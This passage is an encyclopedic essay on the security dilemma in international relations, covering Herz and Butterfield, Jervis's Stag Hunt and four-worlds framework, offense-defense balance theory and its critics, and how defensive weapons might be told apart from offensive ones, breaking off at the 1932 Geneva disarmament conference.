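# The security dilemma and whether defensive systems can be told apart from offensive ones

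## How one state's protection can threaten another

In international relations, the security dilemma is a situation in which many of the things one state does to make itself safer make others less safe, even if none of them wants to attack. A country that fears its neighbor enlarges its army. The neighbor cannot be sure what the army is for, so it enlarges its own, and both have then spent a good deal of money without becoming any safer. Scholars use the idea to explain arms races and some wars, but they disagree about how often states face this dilemma and whether they can escape it.

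The term "security dilemma" comes from the political scientist John Herz. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) traced the problem to anarchy, meaning that groups live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group worries about attack or domination and gathers power to escape the power of the rest. This makes the rest less secure, so they prepare for the worst too. Herz called it a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time. According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Herz thought that fear created a structure of conflict between groups, whereas Butterfield blamed people's inability to see how their own peaceful motives could look threatening to others. Butterfield saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming this mutual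 suspicion, according to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article about Herz.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that "many of the means by which a state tries to increase its security decrease ...". Some protective steps harm nobody. A householder who fears burglars can put bars on the windows or avoid dark streets, and only criminals have reason to object. Such measures are harder to find between states. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy big enough for that could also raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies. Before the First World War the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.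 Jervis judged this half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the Germans knew that in any quarrel the British fleet could threaten their colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

Much of Jervis's article asks when a state can protect itself without threatening others, as bars on a window do, and when its protection threatens them, as a fleet can. He thought the answer depended on whether defending is easier than attacking and whether defensive forces can be told apart from offensive ones. Both questions stem from a simpler one about why states that want peace can fail to get it.

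### Two games and the cost of being exploited

Jervis answered with two games. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. For states, cooperating means disarming and defecting means arming. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with A's ranking first in each cell.

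| Stag Hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would most like to be the only one armed, and in a single round arming is the better choice whatever the other side does. Jervis noted that if the two sides expect to keep meeting indefinitely, arming is no longer the only rational choice, and the game starts to resemble the Stag Hunt.

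The Stag Hunt is the more disturbing of the two because the hunters all want the same outcome most, yet doubt alone can keep them from reaching it. A hunter may suspect that his companion doesn't understand the plan, can't resist a rabbit, or distrusts someone else in the party, and voicing that suspicion makes everyone more nervous.

The worse the worst outcome is, the more confident a hunter must be that the other will stay before it makes sense to stay himself. Suppose, using invented values, that a share of the stag is worth 4, a rabbit caught while the other hunter waits is worth 3, a rabbit when both are chasing is worth 2, and going home with nothing is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the other hunter stays, then staying is worth 4*p* and leaving is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so staying is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Now suppose that a hunter who catches nothing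 will starve, and put that outcome at −7. Staying is then worth 4*p* − 7(1 − *p*), and *p* has to exceed nine-tenths, even though the hunter values the stag as much as before and ranks the four outcomes in the same order.

This is why Jervis held that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what the other does, and its relaxed behavior gives others less to fear. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could protect itself without threatening or harming others because it could wait behind the Channel until a troublemaker had made his intentions clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then. It had to threaten or harm others to protect itself, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of the Italian states.

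Jervis added a caveat that applies to any very effective defense. If a state becomes invulnerable by growing more powerful than most others, it can exploit them from safety, and they have little leverage to restrain it. He thought the best arrangement was one in which a state's protection is mostly passive, and it suffers little when others cheat it but would still lose a lot if cooperation broke down for good.

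Officials have reasoned this way without using game theory. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a "defensive advantage". If only Russia built one, it would gain an "offensive advantage". If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The memorandum therefore favored building. Its author never listed the fourth possibility, that neither side would build, and without it building was bound to look best. He also assumed that a railway to the same district would be defensive if Britain controlled it and offensive if Russia did.

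### How a spiral of arming runs

A spiral begins when one side's answer to a threat becomes a new threat to the other. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, describes one in Cold War Europe. The Soviet Union needed a large army in Eastern Europe to keep control of its client states, but it deployed more forces than this required and configured them to take the offensive. Given those forces and Soviet military doctrine, Western leaders had to assume the worst. The United States therefore developed larger nuclear forces and more varied plans for using them if the Soviet army attacked. These were bound to threaten the Soviet Union, so its leaders had made their country less safe by trying to secure it. Jervis sees no reason to believe that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated an unprovoked all-out attack, at least after 1950.

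One round of this might do little damage, but in Jervis's 1978 account the cycle continues because leaders assume that their rival knows they are peaceful. If the rival nevertheless objects to their weapons, or buys weapons of its own, they conclude that it must be planning aggression. Jervis found a clear example in the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO, the Western military alliance. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and said that any nation which felt the treaty was aimed at it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Both men assumed that the alliance could threaten only an aggressor, so by their reasoning any Soviet complaint was evidence of aggressive intent.

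Leaders who think this way also believe that more arms cost only money, so when in doubt they buy more. But being acutely aware of the security dilemma can also be dangerous. Partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War, the British tended to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany that wanted to keep the peace, but Jervis thinks it helped destroy Europe.

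### Spirals without a dilemma

A greedy state, such as Hitler's Germany, wants to expand even when it is secure. A status-quo state, or security seeker, wants to keep what it has and would expand only to become more secure. In the strict sense, the security dilemma is a problem that status-quo states face. It can set off a spiral of worsening hostility. A greedy state can set off the same spiral, but in that case the two sides' fears do not come from a misunderstanding.

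Shiping Tang (2010), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, strictly separates security dilemmas from spirals. He argues that a security dilemma requires anarchy, uncertainty and fear about the other side's intentions, and an absence of malign intentions. If either side has malign intentions, there is no dilemma, however fast the two sides arm. His example is the steady deterioration of relations between Washington and Moscow from about 1944 to 1948. He calls it a classic spiral but denies that a security dilemma caused it, because Stalin's Soviet Union was a malign state.

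Jervis came to a similar conclusion about the Cold War as a whole, though more hesitantly. He found that its root was a clash of social systems. Soviet leaders expected communism to spread and felt a duty to help it, so they never aimed to freeze the status quo. American leaders would gladly have frozen it, but they didn't believe it would hold, so they often went on the offensive. Jervis did find elements of the dilemma, above all in the arms competition after the mid-1960s, when fear of inferiority drove both governments more than hope of gain. He also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides might give up expansion in exchange for safety. In that case, technology, shifts in relative power or events outside their control prevent both from being safe, and better understanding can do little to change that.

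The historian Francis Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls being stunned by Jervis's article and asking him, "If the Cold War is not a security dilemma, then what is?" Jervis conceded nothing and replied with questions of his own. If the most familiar example fails the test, pure cases may be rare. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, takes nearly the opposite view, that great powers are always under the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. These views differ partly in how they define the dilemma. Tang's test depends on what the states want, while Rosato, as a structural realist, reasons from the conditions that all great powers face. But they also differ in substance, since constant competition would leave little room for one state to reassure another by choosing its weapons carefully.

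Scholars also disagree about whether a state that expands can be a security seeker. Jervis allowed that a state might prefer the status quo and still seize territory to protect its supplies, and he thought this partly explained Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia. Tang rejects the notion of "defensive" expansion. He sees expansion as the mark of malign intentions, and thinks scholars who excuse it can no longer tell benign states from malign ones. Jervis later moved some way toward Tang's view. In 2001 he wrote that some states are so insecure that no reasonable gesture can calm them, and that trying to conciliate one is as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor.

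### Reading a rival's arms and answering them

All of these distinctions depend on motives, which are hard to infer from conduct. A state may commit the same hostile act out of hope of gain or fear of loss. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to press the United States over West Berlin, which sounds offensive, but Jervis asks why he cared so much about West Berlin and finds defensive reasons. Khrushchev wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and to prop up the East German regime. Scholars need archives to sort out such motives and still disagree, while governments have to act without that evidence.

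Booth and Wheeler define the security dilemma as a predicament with two parts. Leaders first face a dilemma of interpretation, in which they must judge whether another state's military preparations are for its own protection or for changing the status quo to its advantage. This is difficult because weapons are ambiguous and nobody can fully know what another country's leaders are thinking. Leaders then face a dilemma of response, which is whether to answer with a show of strength or with reassurance. Misplaced suspicion can produce hostility that neither side wanted, while trusting the other state wrongly can expose their own to coercion. The British government faced both dilemmas in the mid-1930s, when confronting German rearmament risked inflaming German nationalism and accepting it risked giving Germany a head start in an arms race.

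Booth and Wheeler use a different name, "security paradox", for the spiral between states that seek only security. Once a government has concluded that another state is a definite threat, they say it faces a "strategic challenge" and no longer a security dilemma. British ministers who were still unsure about Hitler were therefore in a security dilemma by Booth and Wheeler's definition, but not by Tang's, because Hitler's aims were malign whether or not the ministers knew it. Tang thinks Booth and Wheeler seriously misunderstand the concept. He grants that it is hard to know at the time what a leader really thinks, but treats that as a separate issue. His definition is better for explaining a past war, but Booth and Wheeler's is more useful for judging whether outsiders will accept a new weapon as defensive, because outsiders have to decide based on what they can know.

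### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons created a distinct form of the security dilemma. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Jervis dates the Soviet Union's to the mid-1960s. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can attack without risking its own destruction, a condition called mutual deterrence. Jervis describes it as a situation in which neither side can protect itself, yet he counts it among those that favor cooperation. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both countries would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack, because a less vulnerable rival has less reason to panic. Damage limitation works against mutual deterrence. It means reducing the harm that an enemy's nuclear forces can do, by destroying them before launch or intercepting them afterwards. A government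 may want it only to save its own people's lives, but it also weakens the rival's ability to retaliate.

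## The offense-defense balance and Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to take territory compared with holding it, given technology and geography. Distinguishability is whether the forces that protect a state also let it attack.

A weapon that makes defending easier is not necessarily a defensive weapon, though the two are easy to confuse. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns gave an overwhelming advantage to whoever held the ground, and in much of northern France that was the German army. Once the Germans had dug in, Britain and France found it very hard to push them out.

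### The balance as a ratio of costs

Jervis meant by an offensive advantage that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. In 1998 the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann expressed this idea as a ratio. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, summarize it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. A high ratio favors the defender.

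Suppose two neighboring countries each spend 100 on their forces. At a ratio of 3, an attacker has to spend three times as much as the defender to win, so a country can hold off a force worth 100 with one worth about 33. Both countries have more than they need to be safe, even if their armies are identical and every unit could march across the border. At a ratio of 0.5, an attacker needs to spend only half as much as the defender, so holding off a force worth 100 takes one worth 200. The two countries can't both be safe, because each would have to spend twice as much as the other.

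The ratio also affects how an arms race unfolds. Suppose one country adds 30 to its forces and the other wants to be as safe as before. At a ratio of 3, the other needs to add only 10. The first can respond with a little over 3, and the race dies out after the two have added a total of about 45. At a ratio of 0.5, the other must add 60, the first responds with 120, and the race continues until one of them runs out of money or starts a war. Jervis argued, without the arithmetic, that if the defense was strong enough, each side could ignore most of what the other bought.

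Jervis separated this question about money from one about timing, which is whether it is better, given the forces both sides already have, to strike first or to absorb the other's blow. The answer matters most in a crisis, when a large first-strike advantage can push even peaceful governments into attacking. The two questions are often linked, as *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera 1998) illustrates with a surprise attack that would turn a state's 1-to-2 inferiority into a 2-to-1 superiority. The surprise achieves little if attackers need a 3-to-1 advantage to conquer anything, but it decides the war if they need only 1.5 to 1.

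The offense-defense balance can also differ between the branches of one country's forces. In 1914, the armies of Europe rushed at each other because each side believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. The British and German navies, however, stayed on the defensive. Churchill had boasted that German ships that refused to fight would be "dug out like rats in a hole", but everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns made this impossible.

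Anything that makes an attacker cross more ground, or slows him down in the open, raises the ratio. The British prime minister Arthur Balfour valued Afghanistan in 1903 for its "non-conducting" qualities because, without railways there, Russia could not use its superior numbers against British India. Russia built its own railways to a broader gauge than its neighbors used, which hampered any army crossing the border, including Russia's. Technology has both raised and lowered the ratio. Stronger fortresses favored the defender in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, firearms overcame the old walls at the end of the fifteenth, and the defense regained much of its advantage after about 1660.

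Governments have also tried to shift the offense-defense balance by treaty. The United States could not defend the Philippines without a fleet that endangered Japan, and Japan could not protect its home islands without endangering the Philippines. Under the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, though it refused limits in Hawaii. Japan's fleet was too small to beat the American fleet anywhere except near Japan. An American fleet sailing west would have had no protected bases, and Japanese cruisers and submarines could have worn it down on the way. The arrangement left the Philippines exposed, but Jervis considered it perhaps the most ambitious attempt to strengthen both sides' defenses at once.

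### Why distinguishability matters more

Jervis wrote that a defensive advantage "can only ameliorate the security dilemma", while distinguishability "comes close to abolishing it". The arithmetic above shows why. At a ratio of 3, if a country spends 30 more on a general-purpose army, its neighbor has to spend 10 to be as safe as before. If the 30 goes to forces that cannot attack, the neighbor doesn't need to spend anything.

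Whether defense costs less than offense is independent of whether defensive forces can be told apart from offensive ones. A country might have to spend 200 on fixed guns to stop an invasion force that cost 100. Defending itself would be ruinously expensive, but the guns would threaten nobody. Another country might be able to stop the same force by spending only 33 on troops, but its neighbors would still have some reason to worry because those troops could just as well invade.

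Where outsiders can recognize defensive forces and defending is at least as easy as attacking, status-quo states can identify one another by the weapons they buy. They also get some warning of aggression, because a greedy state has to build offensive weapons before it can attack, and that usually takes time.

Jervis wrote "close to" because some problems remain. If the offense has a large enough advantage, a peaceful state may not be able to afford to protect itself with defensive forces alone, so it may buy offensive ones even though they threaten others. A state whose forces look peaceful today may also have different leaders in ten years.

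### Four worlds

Putting the two variables together gives four possible worlds, which Jervis set out in a table.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | World 1: doubly dangerous | World 2: a security dilemma, but states' security needs may be compatible |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | World 3: no security dilemma, but aggression is possible; status-quo states can behave differently from aggressors, and there is warning | World 4: doubly stable |

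In World 1, peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best way for them to keep what they have. Jervis found no period that fits it exactly, but Europe before the First World War came close. Leaders expected the attacker to win, and they could hardly tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. They raced to arm and, in the summer of 1914, to mobilize. Jervis conceded that his theory could not easily explain how the same powers had got through several earlier crises without a war.

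In a nuclear World 1, both sides would rely on vulnerable missiles and bombers aimed at each other's missiles and bombers, and both would understand this. Whoever fired first might disarm the other. Jervis thought the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had realized how exposed their forces were. He warned that this world could return if both superpowers relied on land-based missiles carrying several warheads each, because a single missile could then destroy several of the enemy's.

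Jervis thought World 2 came closest to most of history. Fortifications and obstacles usually make attacking harder than defending, but states back up their fortresses with armies and mobile guns that could support an attack. A rival therefore can't learn much about a state's intentions from the kind of weapons it has, though it can learn something from the number. A state that settles for fewer arms than its likely enemy can't be planning a conquest for now. A large arsenal is weaker evidence of aggression, since a heavily armed state may only be frightened. In the nuclear version of this world, both sides rely on well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each, and neither believes that a nuclear war could stay limited. It would take more than one missile to destroy one of the enemy's, so an attacker would use up its own force faster than the other side's.

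Jervis had no historical case for World 3. In his hypothetical case, both superpowers keep their missiles on submarines, and anti-submarine weapons work very well. The missiles are for retaliation, which counts as defensive in nuclear strategy. The anti-submarine weapons are offensive because they could destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. A peaceful state could show its intentions by not building them.

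Aggression stays possible in World 3 because a state may see an attack coming and still be unable to stop it. If it takes 200 units of force to hold off 100, a peaceful state that can raise only 150 can't defend itself even with clear warning, and it may decide to strike first while it can. Jervis also expected states to wrongly suspect peaceful ones of aggression. A government that doesn't want to rely on deterrence to protect its cities may build anti-submarine forces and wrongly assume that its peaceful motives are obvious.

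Jervis thought World 4 would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if leaders had understood the technology they had. Germany could have secured itself against enemies on both sides with strong defenses, France could have made its frontier almost impregnable, and nobody would have gained anything by mobilizing first. In the nuclear version, each side keeps its missiles on submarines that the other can't find, and nobody takes limited nuclear war seriously. Disputes over interests other than the homeland would remain, along with violence below the nuclear threshold.

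Jervis used the Europe of the early 1900s to illustrate both the worst world and the best. The weapons were the same in both, and only leaders' beliefs about them differed, which suggests that a balance favoring defense does little for peace if governments don't recognize it.

### Easy conquest as a cause of war

Van Evera built this point about beliefs into a broader theory. He argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, and that the same dangers arise when conquest is hard but leaders think it is easy. He admits that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so by "offense dominant" he means only that conquest is easier than usual.

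He traces ten effects of easy conquest. States are more tempted to expand for gain, and insecure states expand for safety, seeking better borders or more raw materials. Others resist them more fiercely, because a small conquest can lead to a larger one. Striking first becomes more advantageous, as does preventive war, in which a declining state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. Governments act first and present each other with the result instead of consulting, because winning a dispute has become more important than avoiding a fight. They also negotiate less, keep more secrets and arm faster. Finally, states respond to a strong offense by adopting more offensive doctrines and alliances, which make conquest easier still.

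James Fearon objected that easy conquest ought to make governments more careful, because a state could lose everything in a war. Van Evera grants that the logic is sound, but replies that he finds very few historical examples of leaders who argued this way. He also accepts that easy conquest has one restraining effect, which is that peaceful states hurry to help an aggressor's victims when they think they may be next.

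To test the theory, Van Evera rated the offense-defense balance among the European great powers since the late eighteenth century, along with what their elites believed about it. He then compared both with how much war occurred.

| Period | Actual balance favored | Elites thought it favored | Great-power warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
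| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war correlates loosely with the real offense-defense balance and very closely with the perceived one. That comparison depends mostly on the years before 1914, the only period for which he scores the two differently. Machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and railways had made defending much easier, yet all the European powers adopted offensive doctrines. In 1913 Joseph Joffre argued for a larger French standing army on the ground that "the affair will already have been settled" before the reservists could arrive.

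Van Evera finds nine of his ten effects in this period, the exception being reluctance to negotiate. A land arms race from 1912 made Germany fear that it would soon be vulnerable. Partly to prevent this, Germany and Austria set off the July crisis with a fait accompli. Military and political plans were so secret that governments blundered in managing the crisis. Russia and France mobilized early to avoid being caught unprepared. Britain and France felt unable to restrain their ally Russia, which planned to defend itself by attacking and whose defeat they could not risk.

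This is a persuasive account of how a mistaken belief in the offense could turn a crisis into a war, but it is weaker evidence for the general theory. Van Evera estimated the scores himself, knowing when the wars had happened. He calls the test strong because no rival theory claims to explain the whole pattern, but that doesn't make his scores more reliable. The peaceful outcome of the earlier crises, which troubled Jervis, is also awkward for Van Evera, because European leaders believed in the offense then too.

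A belief that defense has the advantage does not always keep the peace. Van Evera points out that in the late 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated the strength of the offense. They were therefore less frightened by Germany's expansion and did less to stop it, which made conquest easier for Hitler. Van Evera doubts that a general belief in the offense would have been safer, because it would have made the early crises more explosive, and the Allies might have moved first in one of them, as Russia did in 1914.

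### Disputes over measurement

Jervis gave an example of how hard the balance is to measure. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, antitank missiles seemed to have restored the advantage of the defense. A missile cost about $20,000 and a tank about $500,000, so a defender could buy 25 missiles for the price of one tank. But these prices do not show how much a defender would have to spend to stop an armored attack. Closer study of the war cast doubt on whether missiles had restored the defense's advantage, and Jervis declined to make a firm judgment.

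In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) collects objections to the theory, though he finds many of them unpersuasive. One is that the concept is unclear. Jack Levy criticized earlier definitions in 1984, and more have appeared since. Bressler and colleagues list several, including the ease of conquest, the characteristics of weapons and the relative resources an attacker needs. Scholars also disagree about whether the balance depends on technology alone and whether it applies to a single campaign or a whole war. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio partly answers this objection by specifying what to compare, and they apply it to whole wars.

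Critics attacked both Glaser and Kaufmann's definition and Van Evera's within a year. In *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues 1998), an exchange of letters, James Davis, Bernard Finel and Stacie Goddard challenged the two articles, and Van Evera, Glaser and Kaufmann replied. According to Lynn-Jones, critics including Davis, Finel, Goddard and Keir Lieber thought that Van Evera had included too much in his offense-defense balance. He counts alliances, the behavior of neutral states and the popularity of governments as well as weapons, doctrine and terrain. The critics argued that nobody can measure such a mixture, and that it makes the claim that war is more likely when conquest is easy a tautology.

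Van Evera thinks some military factors favored offense and others favored defense from 1856 to 1871. He scores the period as favoring aggressors because Britain and Russia had largely stopped helping the victims of attack, which left Prussia free to defeat Austria in 1866. Counting the absence of protectors as part of the balance does bring the cause quite close to the effect, but the claim is not empty. Van Evera proposes to measure the balance by the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. An observer can estimate that chance without knowing whether anyone will attack, so the estimate could be high in a period that turns out to be peaceful.

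Finel and Goddard objected that Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio ignores how the two sides' actions interact in war and confuses the offense-defense balance with power and skill. The ratio does seem to separate the balance from power. At a ratio of 3, a rich state can still conquer a poor one by spending more than three times as much, but the victory is then due to its wealth. Skill is harder to separate. In 1940 Germany concentrated nearly all of its armor in ten independent divisions, while France spread more of its tanks among the infantry. Bressler and colleagues infer that a German attack on France probably favored the offense more than a French attack on Germany would have. If so, the ratio between two neighbors may depend on which one attacks, even in the same year.

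The most damaging criticism is that the balance doesn't predict what it should. Lieber, Fearon and Stephen Biddle tested whether various definitions could explain who wins battles or how often wars occur, and concluded that they could not. At a Harvard conference in 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that it was time to give up on the theory. Van Evera's distinction between real and perceived balances is one reply, since governments that misjudge the balance will not behave as the real balance would predict. But this means that anyone who wants to use the theory to forecast a war needs to know what leaders believe as well as what their weapons can do.

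Lynn-Jones replies by giving up the search for a single balance. He thinks there are several offense-defense theories, with different balances for the world, a region and a pair of states. On this view, a failed test counts only against the version tested. That is reasonable, but it could make the whole approach too hard to refute. The ratio remains useful for working out what would follow if attacking were cheap or expensive, but there is much less reason to trust claims about its current value.

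### When a stronger offense leaves states better off

Jervis and Van Evera both treat a stronger offense as harmful. Bressler and colleagues partly agree, but they use a formal model to argue that an overwhelming offensive advantage can be better for states than a moderate one.

They model two identical states, each with an income of 1 per period. Each state spends a share *a* of its income on arms and consumes the rest. In peacetime, the states split disputed issues evenly. War permanently eliminates the loser. The winner pays the costs of the war, takes the loser's territory and everything in dispute, and never has to buy arms again. An attacker with arms *a* beats a defender with arms *d* with probability *ma*/(*ma* + *d*), where *m* is the offensive advantage. A higher *m* favors the attacker, while a higher value of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio favors the defender, so a ratio of 3 corresponds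 roughly to *m* = 1/3. If the states are equally armed, the attacker wins a quarter of the time when *m* is 1/3 and three-quarters of the time when *m* is 3.

When *m* is very low, a few arms are enough to deter an attack, and both states can consume most of their income. As *m* rises, deterrence takes more arms, so peace becomes more expensive. Eventually no amount of arms that the states can afford will deter an attack, and they go to war. So far, the results match the traditional view.

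But once *m* is above 1 and war is certain, raising it further makes the states better off. Attacking first now matters more than having the larger army, so extra arms are worth less. In the formula, if two equally armed states are at war, a 1 percent increase in the attacker's arms raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points when *m* is 1, 0.19 when *m* is 3 and only 0.09 when *m* is 9. Each state therefore spends less on arms and consumes more. In a more elaborate version, Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations and find that a stronger offense also makes wars shorter and cheaper. Welfare is therefore highest when the defense is very strong, lowest in the middle and somewhat higher again when the offense is very strong.

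The result depends on several assumptions. The states must care more about the present than the future. In the version with fixed war costs, perfectly patient states spend everything they have on arms once war is certain, so a stronger offense saves them nothing. Winning must also be worth its cost, since otherwise neither state attacks, whatever *m* is. Bressler and colleagues note that this condition may fail for two states with second-strike nuclear capabilities. The analysis also assumes that both states know each other's aims and the true value of *m*, that they choose peace where both peace and war are possible outcomes, and that there are no allies or third parties. Welfare means the two states' combined payoffs, with an eliminated state counted as zero from then on, which is a poor measure of what happens to its people.

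The model also has only one kind of arms, which can be used for both attack and defense. In Jervis's terms, it compares World 1 with World 2 and leaves out defenses that threaten nobody.

Bressler and colleagues support their argument with the unification of China and Japan. Better siege methods and military organization helped the state of Qin conquer all of China in nine years, ending more than two centuries of war. Van Evera uses the same Chinese history to show that a stronger offense makes politics more violent. The two readings are compatible, since the violence could worsen until only one state was left.

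Bressler and colleagues urge caution in applying their result. States are still best off when defense is strong, and uniting peacefully is better than conquest. Leaders have also often expected a quick victory and got a long war, as Germany did in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. Their Japanese example also departs from the model, in which a conqueror can disarm because nobody is left to fight. When Toyotomi Hideyoshi had unified Japan in 1590, he had an enormous idle army and other countries within reach. In 1592 he sent it into Korea, starting a six-year war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

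## What makes a weapon or a posture defensive

Jervis proposed a territorial test for telling defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defending means keeping the other side out of one's land, so a purely defensive weapon can do this without being able to enter the other side's land. A wall across a mountain pass meets the test, but a cavalry regiment does not, because it could cross the pass even if its commander only wants to guard it.

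People arguing about the test often mix up weapons, such as tanks and mines, with postures and intentions. A state's posture is all of its forces, where it keeps them and how it plans to use them. Its intentions are what its leaders want. A state can build an offensive posture partly out of defensive weapons, and its posture may suit an attack even if its leaders don't intend one. An objection that disproves the idea of defensive weapons therefore doesn't necessarily disprove the idea of defensive postures.

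### Signs that a force cannot attack

The clearest sign that a weapon is defensive is that it cannot move. Military experts at an interwar disarmament conference decided that armaments that could not move under their own power, or could move only after a long delay, were useful only for defending a state's territory. Fortifications are one example. Jervis adds systems that warn of an attack, and nuclear land mines, which can seal off invasion routes. He thought neighbors would have little to fear from a state that had only forts, immovable guns and enough soldiers to operate them.

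Inspectors need to check even fixed guns, which may be easy to make mobile. In 1932 another group of experts reported that fixed and mobile guns were generally interchangeable, because they differed mostly in the mount. A country with mobile mounts in store could convert a fixed gun in a few hours, while one that had prepared nothing would need two or three months and a metals industry. An inspector who looked only at the fort could not tell how long conversion would take, since the mounts could be stored elsewhere.

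Short range is a weaker sign that a weapon is defensive. Unlike forts, short-range fighters and antiaircraft missiles can advance with an attacking army and cover it, but they cannot reach deep into enemy territory. Jervis thought the United States and Israel would have been more alarmed in the early 1970s if the Soviet Union had given Egypt long-range aircraft instead of short-range ones. Similarly, ships that cannot go far from port are useful only for guarding a coast. By this standard, a system with worldwide reach would look offensive whatever its purpose.

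Some forces can travel but are effective only at home. Passive resistance is the extreme case, because a population can refuse to obey an occupier but can't easily cross a border to hold a sit-in. Morocco came close when it marched civilians into the Spanish Sahara in 1975, though Jervis thought special circumstances explained its success. Guerrillas are also better suited to defense because they depend on civilian support, which they are likely to get only against a foreign invader. If they could operate equally well abroad, and it took ten defenders to destroy each one, they would be a dangerous offensive weapon.

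Alliances may have a similar limitation. The British statesman Lord Castlereagh argued in 1816 that the Quadruple Alliance could not threaten anyone, because only a common danger had brought it together. He had an interest in saying so, but Jervis largely agreed. Partners of equal strength expect to quarrel over the spoils of a conquest, and most major campaigns of expansion have had one dominant nation behind them, such as Napoleon's France.

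Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, since a hidden weapon deters nobody. Many countries forbid people to carry concealed weapons for this reason. Equipment for getting past barriers is also suspect. Lynn-Jones regards military bridging equipment as almost unambiguously offensive, since its main use is to get attacking troops across rivers inside enemy territory. However, a defender whose own bridges were down would want some too.

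### What recognizable defenses would make possible

If outsiders can recognize defensive forces, peaceful states can identify one another and get warning of aggression. Jervis also expected that they could agree to ban weapons useful for attacking.

Governments look for signs of aggression in what their rivals do. In 1906 Russia protested about British activities in a district of Persia. Britain replied that the district could matter to Russia only if Russia wanted to attack the Indian frontier, or to make Britain think it would. In 1930 the United States insisted on limiting Japan to 60 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, rather than the 70 percent Japan wanted, and a Japanese spokesman said the Americans seemed to be keeping open the possibility of attack. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain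 answered that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms.

Chamberlain's suspicion was right, though such reasoning can also lead a government to mistake a frightened state for an aggressor. These governments were all reacting to features of a rival's posture, namely where it wanted to be and how much weaponry it had, rather than to a kind of weapon that is offensive in itself.

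President Franklin Roosevelt argued for a ban on offensive weapons in 1933, telling the disarmament conference in Geneva that if every nation gave up the weapons that make a successful attack possible, defenses would automatically become impregnable. Few treaties have attempted this. Jervis cited the naval agreements of 1922 and the treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles as examples. He concluded from the scarcity of such treaties that either states are not always willing to guarantee one another's security or offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart.

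### The disarmament conference of 1932–33

The World Disarmament Conference, which the League of Nations opened in Geneva in February 1932, faced the difficulty of telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. According to Ter Borg (1992), in *Reducing Offensive Capabilities*, most people involved wanted above all to prevent a "lightning attack" by banning the weapons it would require. In April the delegates unanimously adopted a proposal by the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, with a French amendment. Commissions for land, sea and air then had to identify the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defense, or most threatening to civilians.

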